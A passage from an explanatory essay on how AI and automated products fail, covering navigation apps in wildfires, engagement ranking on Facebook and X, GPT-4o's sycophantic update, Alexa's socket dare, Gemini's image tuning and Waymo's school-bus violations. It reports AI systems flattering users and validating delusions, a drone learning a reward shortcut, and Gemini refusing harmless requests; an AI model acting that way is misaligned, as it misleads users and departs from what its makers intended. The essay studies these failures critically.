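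According to Fortune, Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, not that it had then pulled over, dragging her. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it believed Cruise had failed to disclose this second movement, as Cruise acknowledged in its own statement. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had played or tried to play a video of the whole event at meetings with officials. But connection problems kept some officials from seeing the pullover, and the staff did not mention it aloud. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports the firm's conclusion that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead. It also reports that Cruise apologised for the woman's injuries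 and for breaching the trust of regulators and the public.

### Navigation apps in the 2017 fires

In December 2017, wildfires spread into parts of Los Angeles. One of them, the Skirball fire, forced people to evacuate more than 700 homes in the Bel-Air area and closed part of a major motorway. When drivers looked for another route, their phones directed them towards the fire.

A navigation app's objective is, roughly, to minimise travel time. Traffic is a useful guide because empty roads are usually fast. In Bel-Air, the roads were empty because the residents had fled. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes a Los Angeles Times reporter's summary of the police warning that the apps were steering people onto "more open routes" through neighbourhoods on fire. USA Today's *Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017) likewise traced the problem to how such apps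 help people avoid congestion. The evacuation had made empty roads a sign of danger instead of a good route, much as the dog mess made every extra metre of cleaning harmful in the Newtons' house.

The apps seem to have caused delay and danger rather than injuries. Slate's *Can You Trust Navigation Apps During a Major Emergency?* (2017) reported that officials at closed roads had to turn back cars that apps had sent there. City councilman Paul Koretz complained in a motion on 8 December that Waze and Google Maps had guided drivers into evacuation areas and caused congestion where officials were trying to close streets, Orange County Coast reported. A police spokesman told CBS News (2017) that some apps might be smarter than others in an emergency, but he advised caution with all of them.

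A spokeswoman for Waze, which Google owned, told Carrier Management (2017) that the fires were moving so fast that the company was having difficulty keeping up. She said it was working with the city's transport department to identify fire zones and had marked about 150 stretches of road as closed, up from about 110 in a statement hours earlier.

This account is partly credible. Waze could not route drivers around a closed road without data showing the closure, and once it had that data it could act on it without changing its objective. The omission was therefore partly a lack of data. But an open road may still have a fire at the end of it. If the objective covers only travel time, the app can rate such a road highly until an official closes it. Waze had left the judgement of danger to whoever reported closures, which works for roadworks but fails when a fire moves faster than the reports.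 Wildfires are common enough in southern California that this looks like an oversight. The pages of complaints from drivers gave the company a reason to reconsider the design.

### A supermarket's recipe bot

In 2023, the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave offered customers an AI recipe generator, the Savey Meal-bot, to help them use up leftovers. The bot wrote recipes combining whatever ingredients a customer typed in, whether or not they were food. That August, a political commentator entered some household cleaning products, and the bot produced a recipe for a mixture that would have given off chlorine gas, which it described as a refreshing drink. Other users obtained recipes containing glue and ant poison.

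Nobody appears to have made any of these dishes, so the recipes created a hazard but no known injury. The company blamed a small minority of customers for using the tool inappropriately and promised to keep refining its controls. It also pointed to its terms, which required users to be adults. A notice with the bot advised users to use their own judgement and did not guarantee that a recipe would be fit to eat.

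The customers were plainly testing the bot, as the pranksters had tested Tay. The mower and the robotaxi had trouble sensing the danger, but here the customer typed in the name of the dangerous product. Pak'nSave could have accepted only ingredients from a list of foods, which a supermarket already has. Accepting anything a customer typed was a design choice. The company probably failed to consider what people might type, although the notice shows that it had foreseen recipes that nobody should eat.

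## What happens when a product is tuned to clicks, approval or time spent?

Failures are harder to spot when a company tunes a product to clicks, approval or time spent, because each output can look harmless. The Savey Meal-bot's recipe for chlorine gas was obviously wrong, but one angry post in a news feed or one flattering reply from a chatbot seems ordinary. The harm comes from how often such posts and replies appear, which nobody can judge by looking at just one.

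Rudner and Toner consider slow failures of this kind more worrying for policymakers than a simulated robot exploiting a bug, which engineers usually notice before release. Their example is engagement, the industry's term for clicks, time spent and similar behaviour. A platform presumably wants to keep people engaged without radicalising any of them, but its objective includes only engagement.

### How a good proxy stops working

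Clicks start out as a reasonable proxy for value, since people tend to click on what interests them. They also click on what provokes them. Suppose a post's click score is C = V + P, where V is its value to the reader and P is its power to provoke, each measured from the average post. If V and P vary independently along bell curves, posts with a score of C have an average value of

C × σ<sub>V</sub>² / (σ<sub>V</sub>² + σ<sub>P</sub>²)

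where σ<sub>V</sub> and σ<sub>P</sub> are the standard deviations, which measure how widely each quantity varies. If the two vary equally, posts that score 10 have an average value of 5, so ranking by clicks serves readers fairly well. If provocation varies three times as widely as value, the same score of 10 goes with an average value of only 1.

Ranking posts by clicks can do readers a little good, but it can become harmful when publishers respond to the ranking. A publisher has limited staff, so time spent on provocative posts leaves less for useful ones. If provocative posts get more clicks per hour of work, clicks rise while the value to readers falls, and a company that tracks only clicks sees steady improvement. The same thing can happen with a chatbot even without publishers, because training changes the chatbot itself toward whatever wins approval.

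### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed, where users spent most of their time on the site. Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the company would favour posts that started conversations between people. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it.

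Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to describe a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually leave. Facebook responded with a measure called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text five, and a significant comment or reshare 30. Multipliers then adjusted the score depending on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

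Facebook used these points to measure success and arranged the feed to produce as many as possible. Two imaginary posts show what that favours, leaving out the multipliers:

| Interaction | Points each | Family photo | Angry political post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 200 | 20 |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 5 | 40 |
| Total interactions | | 215 | 100 |
| MSI score | | 400 | 1,420 |

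The political post gets fewer than half as many interactions but more than three times the score. Its 40 comments could all be insults, because the reported formula ignores the content of comments. Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about a similar real post, a list of things that white people are "guilty of saying". It drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race.

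The angry-face emoji attracted most of the later publicity. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported that Facebook had given emoji reactions, including "angry", extra weight in the feed. According to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*, staff proposed reducing that weight in 2019, but the company did not cut it until 2020, when a reaction fell to one and a half times the weight of a like. In the example above, that cut alone would still leave the political post ahead, with 1,280 points to 365, because most of its score comes from comments.

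Facebook's data scientists wrote that the change had had "unhealthy side effects" on political and news content. Researchers at the company found misinformation, toxicity and violent content unusually common among reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had caused its posts to go from 50 percent negative to 80 percent negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The parties, like Peretti, had something to gain from a different algorithm, and the researchers had no unaffected parties to compare them with. But in Facebook's own surveys in the summer of 2018, many users also felt that their feeds had got worse.

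The change did some of what Facebook intended. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, and users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. The change also slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day.

Facebook's replies were partly fair. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. That is true, but the staff had made the narrower claim that the change was making Facebook an angrier place. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team working to limit the damage.

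That team had found a partial fix. Part of the formula boosted posts that were likely to collect comments and shares as they passed down a long chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health information limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led work on the problem, then proposed going further. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI. Whatever Facebook had overlooked in 2018, in 2020 it chose to judge a fix by the same measure that had caused the problem.

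### What experiments on feeds have found

It is hard to separate a ranking algorithm's effect from users' own choices using internal memos, since someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts in any feed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users. One was the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, collected by a browser extension, and the other was the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. The users rated all of these tweets in random order.

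Milli and colleagues reported the differences in standard deviations (SD), where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24 SD). They also left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17 SD). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall (0.06 SD), but they liked its political choices less (0.18 SD). The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the study captured one moment, so it could not measure lasting effects.

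A later study of X (formerly Twitter) suggests one reason for the pattern. Researchers compared the feeds of 715 American users with their stated values. The algorithm tended to amplify posts that conflicted with those values, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but they often replied to things that annoyed them. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of interactions but had an outsized effect on the feed, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The study was observational, but X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed the mechanism. He said the company had since given friends' posts a 15-fold boost in the part of the system that predicts replies, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

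Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment on another network, Bluesky, where the researchers had full control of the algorithm. They randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Compared with a feed that showed the newest posts first, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly.

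These studies consistently show that engagement ranking makes the political posts in people's feeds angrier, but the evidence that it changes people's politics is much more mixed. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. Those users spent less time on the platforms, but their attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

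In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suspected that switching an algorithm off might not undo its effects. In 2023 they assigned 4,965 X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12. Switching it off had no comparable effect on people who had previously used the algorithmic feed. One explanation is that users had followed conservative activists while the algorithm was on and kept following them afterwards. Neither switch affected party identification, well-being or affective polarisation (the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one). The estimated effect of switching the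 algorithm on comes from only about 1,200 people, all of whom had chosen to avoid the default feed.

Changing how many hostile political posts people see does seem to affect their feelings towards the other party, though only slightly. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week. Showing fewer posts that were hostile to the other party or to democratic norms warmed users' feelings towards the other party by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale, and showing more cooled them by 2.5. Neither change significantly affected engagement. Hostile political posts also attracted no more engagement than moderate ones, which suggests that outrage is not always what holds people's attention.

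*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer experiment, which tested five alternative rankings for six months on 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X. On average, the rankings reduced polarisation by 0.03 SD, or 1.5 degrees on the same kind of scale. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so a less divisive feed does not always reduce the time people spend on a platform. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences.

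### The flattering version of ChatGPT

AI researchers use the word sycophancy for a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

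OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

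An example with invented numbers shows how adding a sensible signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 5 and 8. If the ratings have weight w, the frank answer scores 8 + 5w in total and the flattering one 6 + 8w. The frank answer scores higher as long as w is below two-thirds. Above that, training favours the flattering answer, even though the main signal still rates the frank one two points higher.

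OpenAI has not published its weights, and its two explanations differ in emphasis. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, cited too much focus on short-term feedback. The second cited several changes, including memory changes and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

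OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the sycophancy. The offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their responses with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it, but this was weak reassurance because the tests measured approval and the update had trained the model partly on approval. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company relied on the evaluation and A/B test results instead.

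OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. A New York Times investigation gave a different account, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. In that account, the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that the version OpenAI released was too sycophantic, but that version had won the A/B tests because users came back more often. If so, the company overruled a specific warning rather than a vague unease. Either way, OpenAI had already considered the problem, because its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and the reward departed from that specification.

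OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

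The rollback may have restored a product that was already harmful. The same investigation, reprinted in The Star as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), describes emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March, a month before the update. The senders believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe.

### How much chatbots flatter now

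OpenAI later trained against sycophancy, using a reward signal described in its GPT-5 documentation, as *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes. But sycophancy remains common across the industry. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading consumer chatbots in September 2026, such as GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Another model counted the considerations for and against the user's position in each first reply. All 102 models gave more support than opposition on average and tended to agree with users and flatter them.

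The same paper found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. About three-quarters of the models were less sycophantic than the baseline, an average of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. A surplus of supporting points is not always a fault, since some plans deserve support. Counting only first replies also misses anything that builds up over a long conversation, and OpenAI's first explanation traced part of its own mistake to such effects.

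Some tests of sycophancy allow for the possibility that the user is right. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gave ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash descriptions of personal conflicts, including pairs that told the same story from opposite sides. A model that takes the user's side in both versions is agreeing with whoever is asking. The researchers ran the same 1,000 prompts through the consumer apps and through the programming interfaces that software developers use. The results differed, so a score measured through a programming interface may not describe the app that consumers use.

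Training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, according to a paper published in Nature in April 2026 and cited in *Pander Score* (2026).

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provides the clearest evidence of harm to users. People who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to take steps to repair it than people who used a less flattering one. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain the difference. Yet in two studies, participants rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. A company that chose between the two versions by asking users would therefore have picked the one that made them less willing to repair their conflicts.

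### Are users getting what they want?

Nobody forces people to open Facebook or ChatGPT, and those who do choose to give up their time. OpenAI spokeswoman Hannah Wong made this case in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, saying that the company watches whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". A maker that ignored this behaviour would have to rely on its own opinion of what is good for people.

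Some of the evidence supports her. Users in Milli and colleagues' study slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, and users of Stray and colleagues' alternative rankings had slightly worse experiences. What people say they want can also be a poor guide. When Milli and colleagues rebuilt each feed from the tweets its user had asked to see more of, it became less angry and partisan, but almost all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same.

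Users can return to a product without approving of everything in it. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), X users set up feeds according to their own values, and the resulting order of posts had no correlation with the engagement ranking. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished between news that draws engagement and news that an ideal feed would put first. On Bluesky, people whose feed played down toxic posts and very frequent posters enjoyed the platform more after the election than people with the engagement-based feed. The argument that users choose these products also leaves out people who made no such choice, such as the other person in a quarrel when only one side has discussed it with a chatbot.

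The experiments can show whether a measure such as replies or thumbs-up ratings differs from what users say they want, and they have found that it does on politics and personal advice. They can also show whether changing the measure reduces a particular harm, and how much user attention the company loses as a result. They cannot settle how much a user's considered wishes should count against what the same user clicks on impulse. An average effect across thousands of people, which may be close to zero, also cannot show what a product did to one of them. Courts have to decide what the product did to a particular user in the trials over social media and in the lawsuits over chatbots and users' deaths.

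## What happens when a product meets a situation its makers did not cover?

A maker may be able to recognise the right behaviour but check it in only some of the situations a product will meet. The product then has to extrapolate to the rest. Amodei and colleagues call the problem of keeping a system safe with such limited checking "scalable oversight". In their example, an office cleaning robot can throw away the wrong thing even if staff correctly answer every question it asks, because it cannot ask about every item.

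### Two rules that pass the same test

Suppose the staff check the robot on four objects and it sorts them all correctly. It could be throwing away anything lighter than 20 grams (rule A) or anything nobody would want back (rule B).

| Object | Weight | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet wrapper (checked) | 1 g | Throw away | Throw away |
| Used tissue (checked) | 2 g | Throw away | Throw away |
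| Phone (checked) | 180 g | Keep | Keep |
| Mug (checked) | 350 g | Keep | Keep |
| Earring (new) | 3 g | Throw away | Keep |

Testing the robot on another thousand wrappers and phones would not show whether it has rule A or rule B, because both rules give the same result for all of them. A test with one light but valuable object would show this, but only if somebody thinks to run it.

There are many possible rules besides A and B. If the office contains ten kinds of object and a rule assigns "keep" or "throw away" to each, there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible rules. Checking four kinds leaves 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 rules that fit every check, and only one of these is right about all ten kinds. For any unchecked object, 32 of the 64 give the wrong answer, so the staff can't tell from the checks alone what the robot will do with the earring. They have to assume that it has learned a sensible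 rule. That is often reasonable, but the robot could have learned a rule based on weight, which is much easier to measure than whether somebody wants an object back.

### Alexa's challenge

In December 2021, a ten-year-old American girl asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for a challenge. Alexa read out a dare it had found on the web, which involved a coin and a live electrical socket. The girl's mother, Kristin Livdahl, was there to intervene and described the exchange on Twitter. Nobody was hurt. Amazon said it had acted quickly to fix the error once it knew about it.

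Reading out a web page that matches the user's words works well for most factual questions. It fails when a child who wants something to do asks for a "challenge", because pages about dangerous dares closely match that word. The page Alexa quoted had apparently described the dare to warn people about it.

Any Amazon employee who had seen the answer would have rejected it. One person could have given the speaker a few hundred requests typical of bored children and read the replies in perhaps a few days. This test might well have caught the answer, since the craze had been circulating for about a year, but Amazon would have had to repeat the test as the web changed. Amazon could also have stopped Alexa from taking suggested activities from the open web. That would have required less checking, but Alexa would then have had to refuse many harmless requests or answer them from a staff-approved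 list.

### Gemini's historical scenes

Google added a new image generator to its Gemini chatbot in February 2024. Within weeks, users were posting images in which it had depicted German soldiers of 1943 and America's founding fathers as people of various ethnicities. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in a company blog post the next day. Google wanted the feature to work for users all over the world, and somebody who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may well want to see a range of people. So Google tuned Gemini to show a range, but the tuning failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Raghavan also said the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

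On this account, Google knew what it wanted. For a request for dog walkers, varying the people in every picture gives the same results as varying them only when the request leaves their identity open. The two approaches give different results when a request names a time and place. Google had a good reason to do some tuning of this kind, because image generators trained on unbalanced collections of pictures tend to reproduce the imbalance.

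One person could have checked the results of a few dozen requests naming historical groups in less than a day. That March, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company had messed up, mostly by not testing thoroughly. The repair took months. Gemini did not start generating images of people again until late August, and then only for paying users at first.

### Crash Detection on the ski slopes

In September 2022, Apple introduced Crash Detection on the iPhone 14 and its new watches. When the sensors detect what looks like a severe car crash, the device sounds an alarm. If the user does not respond within about 20 seconds, it calls emergency services and plays a recorded message with the user's location. Apple said it had trained the software on more than a million hours of driving and crash data.

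A roller coaster also involves high speed, sudden stops and a lot of noise. That October, the Wall Street Journal reported that the dispatch centre near Kings Island, an amusement park in Ohio, had received at least six automated calls from people on rides. Skiing caused far more calls. In December, the Colorado Sun reported that the dispatch centre in Summit County, Colorado, had taken 71 automated calls from its ski areas in one weekend, none of them for an emergency. The same centre received 185 between 13 and 22 January, according to the New York Times. In Japan, a fire department in the mountains of Nagano received 919 emergency calls in about five weeks, of which 134, or roughly one in seven, were false calls, mostly from skiers' phones.

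A skier in thick clothing may not notice the alarm in time to cancel the call. Dispatchers cannot safely ignore a silent caller, so they have to ring back and sometimes send a ski patrol to look. Much of the work of handling the feature's mistakes therefore falls on dispatch centres rather than on the Apple customers who benefit from it.

Apple released software updates in November 2022 and February 2023 that it described only as "optimizations" to Crash Detection. Summit County's January figures came after the first update, so that update had not solved the problem there.

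Apple could have found that skiing triggers false crash alerts by sending testers skiing. If a phone raises a false alarm once in every 500 days on the slopes, an invented but plausible rate, then 50 testers skiing for 20 days each should see about two. The test would cost lift passes and a few weeks' wages, which is very little for Apple. At the same rate, 10,000 skiers would trigger 20 emergency calls a day. Making the detector less sensitive would be a riskier remedy, because it might then miss a real crash with an unconscious driver.

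### Waymo and stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arm out, and to wait until it moves off. Georgia has a similar law. On 22 September 2025, a driverless taxi run by Waymo came up to a stopped school bus from a side street in Atlanta. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm. Waymo said the bus had been blocking a driveway its car was leaving and that the lights and stop sign were not visible from there, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

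NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October after a media report of the incident. Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it highly likely that there had been other such incidents. Austin's school district already had evidence of them from cameras on its buses, and by late November it had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars. In one, NewsNation reported, a car stopped for a student crossing the road and then accelerated before the student had finished crossing.

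#### Two instructions that came into conflict

Waymo gave its explanation in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December and covering 3,067 vehicles. The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. This had caused no known trouble until a software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to make room.

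The instructions to wait for a stopped bus and to keep out of a bus's way are both sensible. They conflict only when a car treats a stationary bus as if the car were blocking it. The old prediction method seems to have prevented this. The fix stopped the software from prioritizing keeping out of the way over waiting. Jones's simplified Roomba already had a priority rule of this kind, which put Escape ahead of Cruise.

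Waymo traced 12 citations, and no collisions, to this fault. The district counted 19 violations, and the fault does not obviously explain the videos in which cars never stopped for the bus. The recall may therefore have described only part of the problem, although the same update also changed other aspects of how the cars behave around school buses.

Waymo would probably have found the fault if it had driven each new release past a parked school bus with its stop arm out, placing the car where it might seem to be in the way. Austin's school district later helped run a test of this kind, which shows what one requires. In early December the district lent Waymo a car park, seven buses and some staff for four hours, and Waymo brought two cars, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo had review procedures that could have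 included such a test. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, told a Senate committee in *Written Testimony* (Peña, 2026) that the company uses 12 methods to evaluate its system and issues no software update without three layers of review. But the district's transport director said that Waymo's cars committed two or three more violations after the session, so even a test designed around this problem did not catch everything.

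#### After the update

Waymo installed the new software between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November the district complained of five more violations since the company wrote that updates were in place. These were weak evidence against the repair, because the latest of the five occurred on 14 November, before every car had the new software. The later violations are stronger evidence against it, and by mid-January the district's total had reached 24.

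The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5.20 to 9.30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. In an email of 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office asked whether Waymo had done so or planned to. Waymo had not done so, and when it announced the recall, it said it would not suspend service and believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). If it had agreed to the district's request, Waymo would have lost about eight hours of business every school day, including both rush hours.

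One of the January violations also had a human cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

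Like the office robot, the car relied on a person in a case it could not resolve, and the person was wrong. Waymo could have required a second assistant to confirm any "No" to that question, or kept the car still until the bus left. Either measure would usually have caused no more than a short delay, and the car had no passengers.

#### Are human drivers any better?

The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for that bus, but it then drove past. Four human drivers had passed the bus before it did, and another passed after it. Waymo has consistently argued that human drivers are worse. In a January statement quoted by Education Week (2026), Peña said that Waymo's cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week and that the company was confident they did better than human drivers.

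*Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, an opinion column in School Transportation News, calculates that Waymo cars in Austin illegally passed school buses 65 times as often per vehicle as human-driven vehicles did. It reports about 8,000 illegal passes by human drivers between mid-August and 10 February, and 25 by Waymo cars, which it estimates made up just over 100 of the area's 2.1 million vehicles.

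That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because a taxi spends far more of the day on the road than a private car. NHTSA estimates that Waymo has 2,000 cars and that they drive two million miles a week, or 1,000 miles per car. If a private car covers 250 miles a week, the ratio falls from 65 to about 16. It would probably fall further if the count left out vehicles that never go near an Austin school bus.

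Peña's claim depends on a different figure, the share of encounters with a stopped bus that end in an illegal pass. Nobody seems to have published that figure for human drivers. School Transportation News' *Illegal School Bus Passing Numbers Indicate Decrease, 'Still Too Many'* describes a national survey in which 101,334 bus drivers reported 56,024 illegal passes in one day, or about one for every two bus drivers, but they did not count the cars that stopped. Waymo's safety board looked at rates for human drivers before it decided on the recall, but the recall report does not include those rates.

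Human drivers and Waymo's cars also respond differently to a fine. Only about 1 percent of the people ticketed in Austin offend again, according to the column. Waymo's cars share their software, so a $300 ticket doesn't affect how they drive until the company changes the code. An update can then improve the whole fleet within days.

#### The second investigation

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation into Waymo's school bus incidents and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to review whether the repair was adequate. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the software update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (quoted in Bot Mutiny,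 *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

Both statements may be true. Even if most incidents happened after the update, they did not necessarily become more frequent, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the repair, and NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential. But the update did not end the violations. Citations are also an incomplete measure, because a car that passes a bus without a camera is much less likely to be cited. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the repair was adequate, and its query could lead to another recall.

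Waymo has been more willing to keep its cars out of other situations they handle badly. In 2026 it issued one recall because its software could let a car slow down but still drive into standing water on faster roads, and another because cars could enter closed motorway construction zones at speed. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions while it worked on a remedy for the first problem, and it restricted motorway driving because of the second. A maker loses business when it limits where its product operates, but it doesn't have to think of every case in advance.

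## What happens when the data are poor?

Makers often train a product on examples, or have it look up information, because they cannot write a rule for every case. The product then depends on that data, which can be faulty in at least four ways.

A company training a robot vacuum's camera system to recognise dog mess could end up with poor data in several ways. If every training photo shows a pale floor, the data leave out homes with dark carpets. If a worker tags some brown socks as dog mess, those labels are wrong. If the company collects photos from an unreliable source, such as the web, some may show plastic fakes. If staff photograph all the real mess on the same rug, the system may learn to recognise the rug, since the two appear together in the data only because of how the company took the photos.

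*Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) describes a drone that learned an unintended pattern from its training. Engineers were training it to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it left the circle, they switched it off and somebody carried it back inside. The drone learned to fly out of the circle when it got near the edge, because leaving had reliably brought it closer to the centre.

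### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one model learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, but asthmatic patients with pneumonia died less often than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. People with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble and seek help sooner, as the project's doctors suggested in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*.

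Some invented death rates show why the rule was dangerous. Suppose 20 percent of asthmatic patients would die without intensive care and 5 percent would die with it. If nine in ten receive it, the recorded death rate for all asthmatic patients is (0.9 × 5) + (0.1 × 20) = 6.5 percent. About 11 percent of all patients died in one of the project's datasets, so asthma would appear to protect people from dying. A hospital that sent asthmatic patients home because of their low recorded death rate would deny them the intensive care that had lowered it.

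Ordinary testing would have favoured a model that mistakenly treated asthma as protective. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so such a model predicted their deaths more accurately. Caruana (2022) makes this point about several such patterns in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*.

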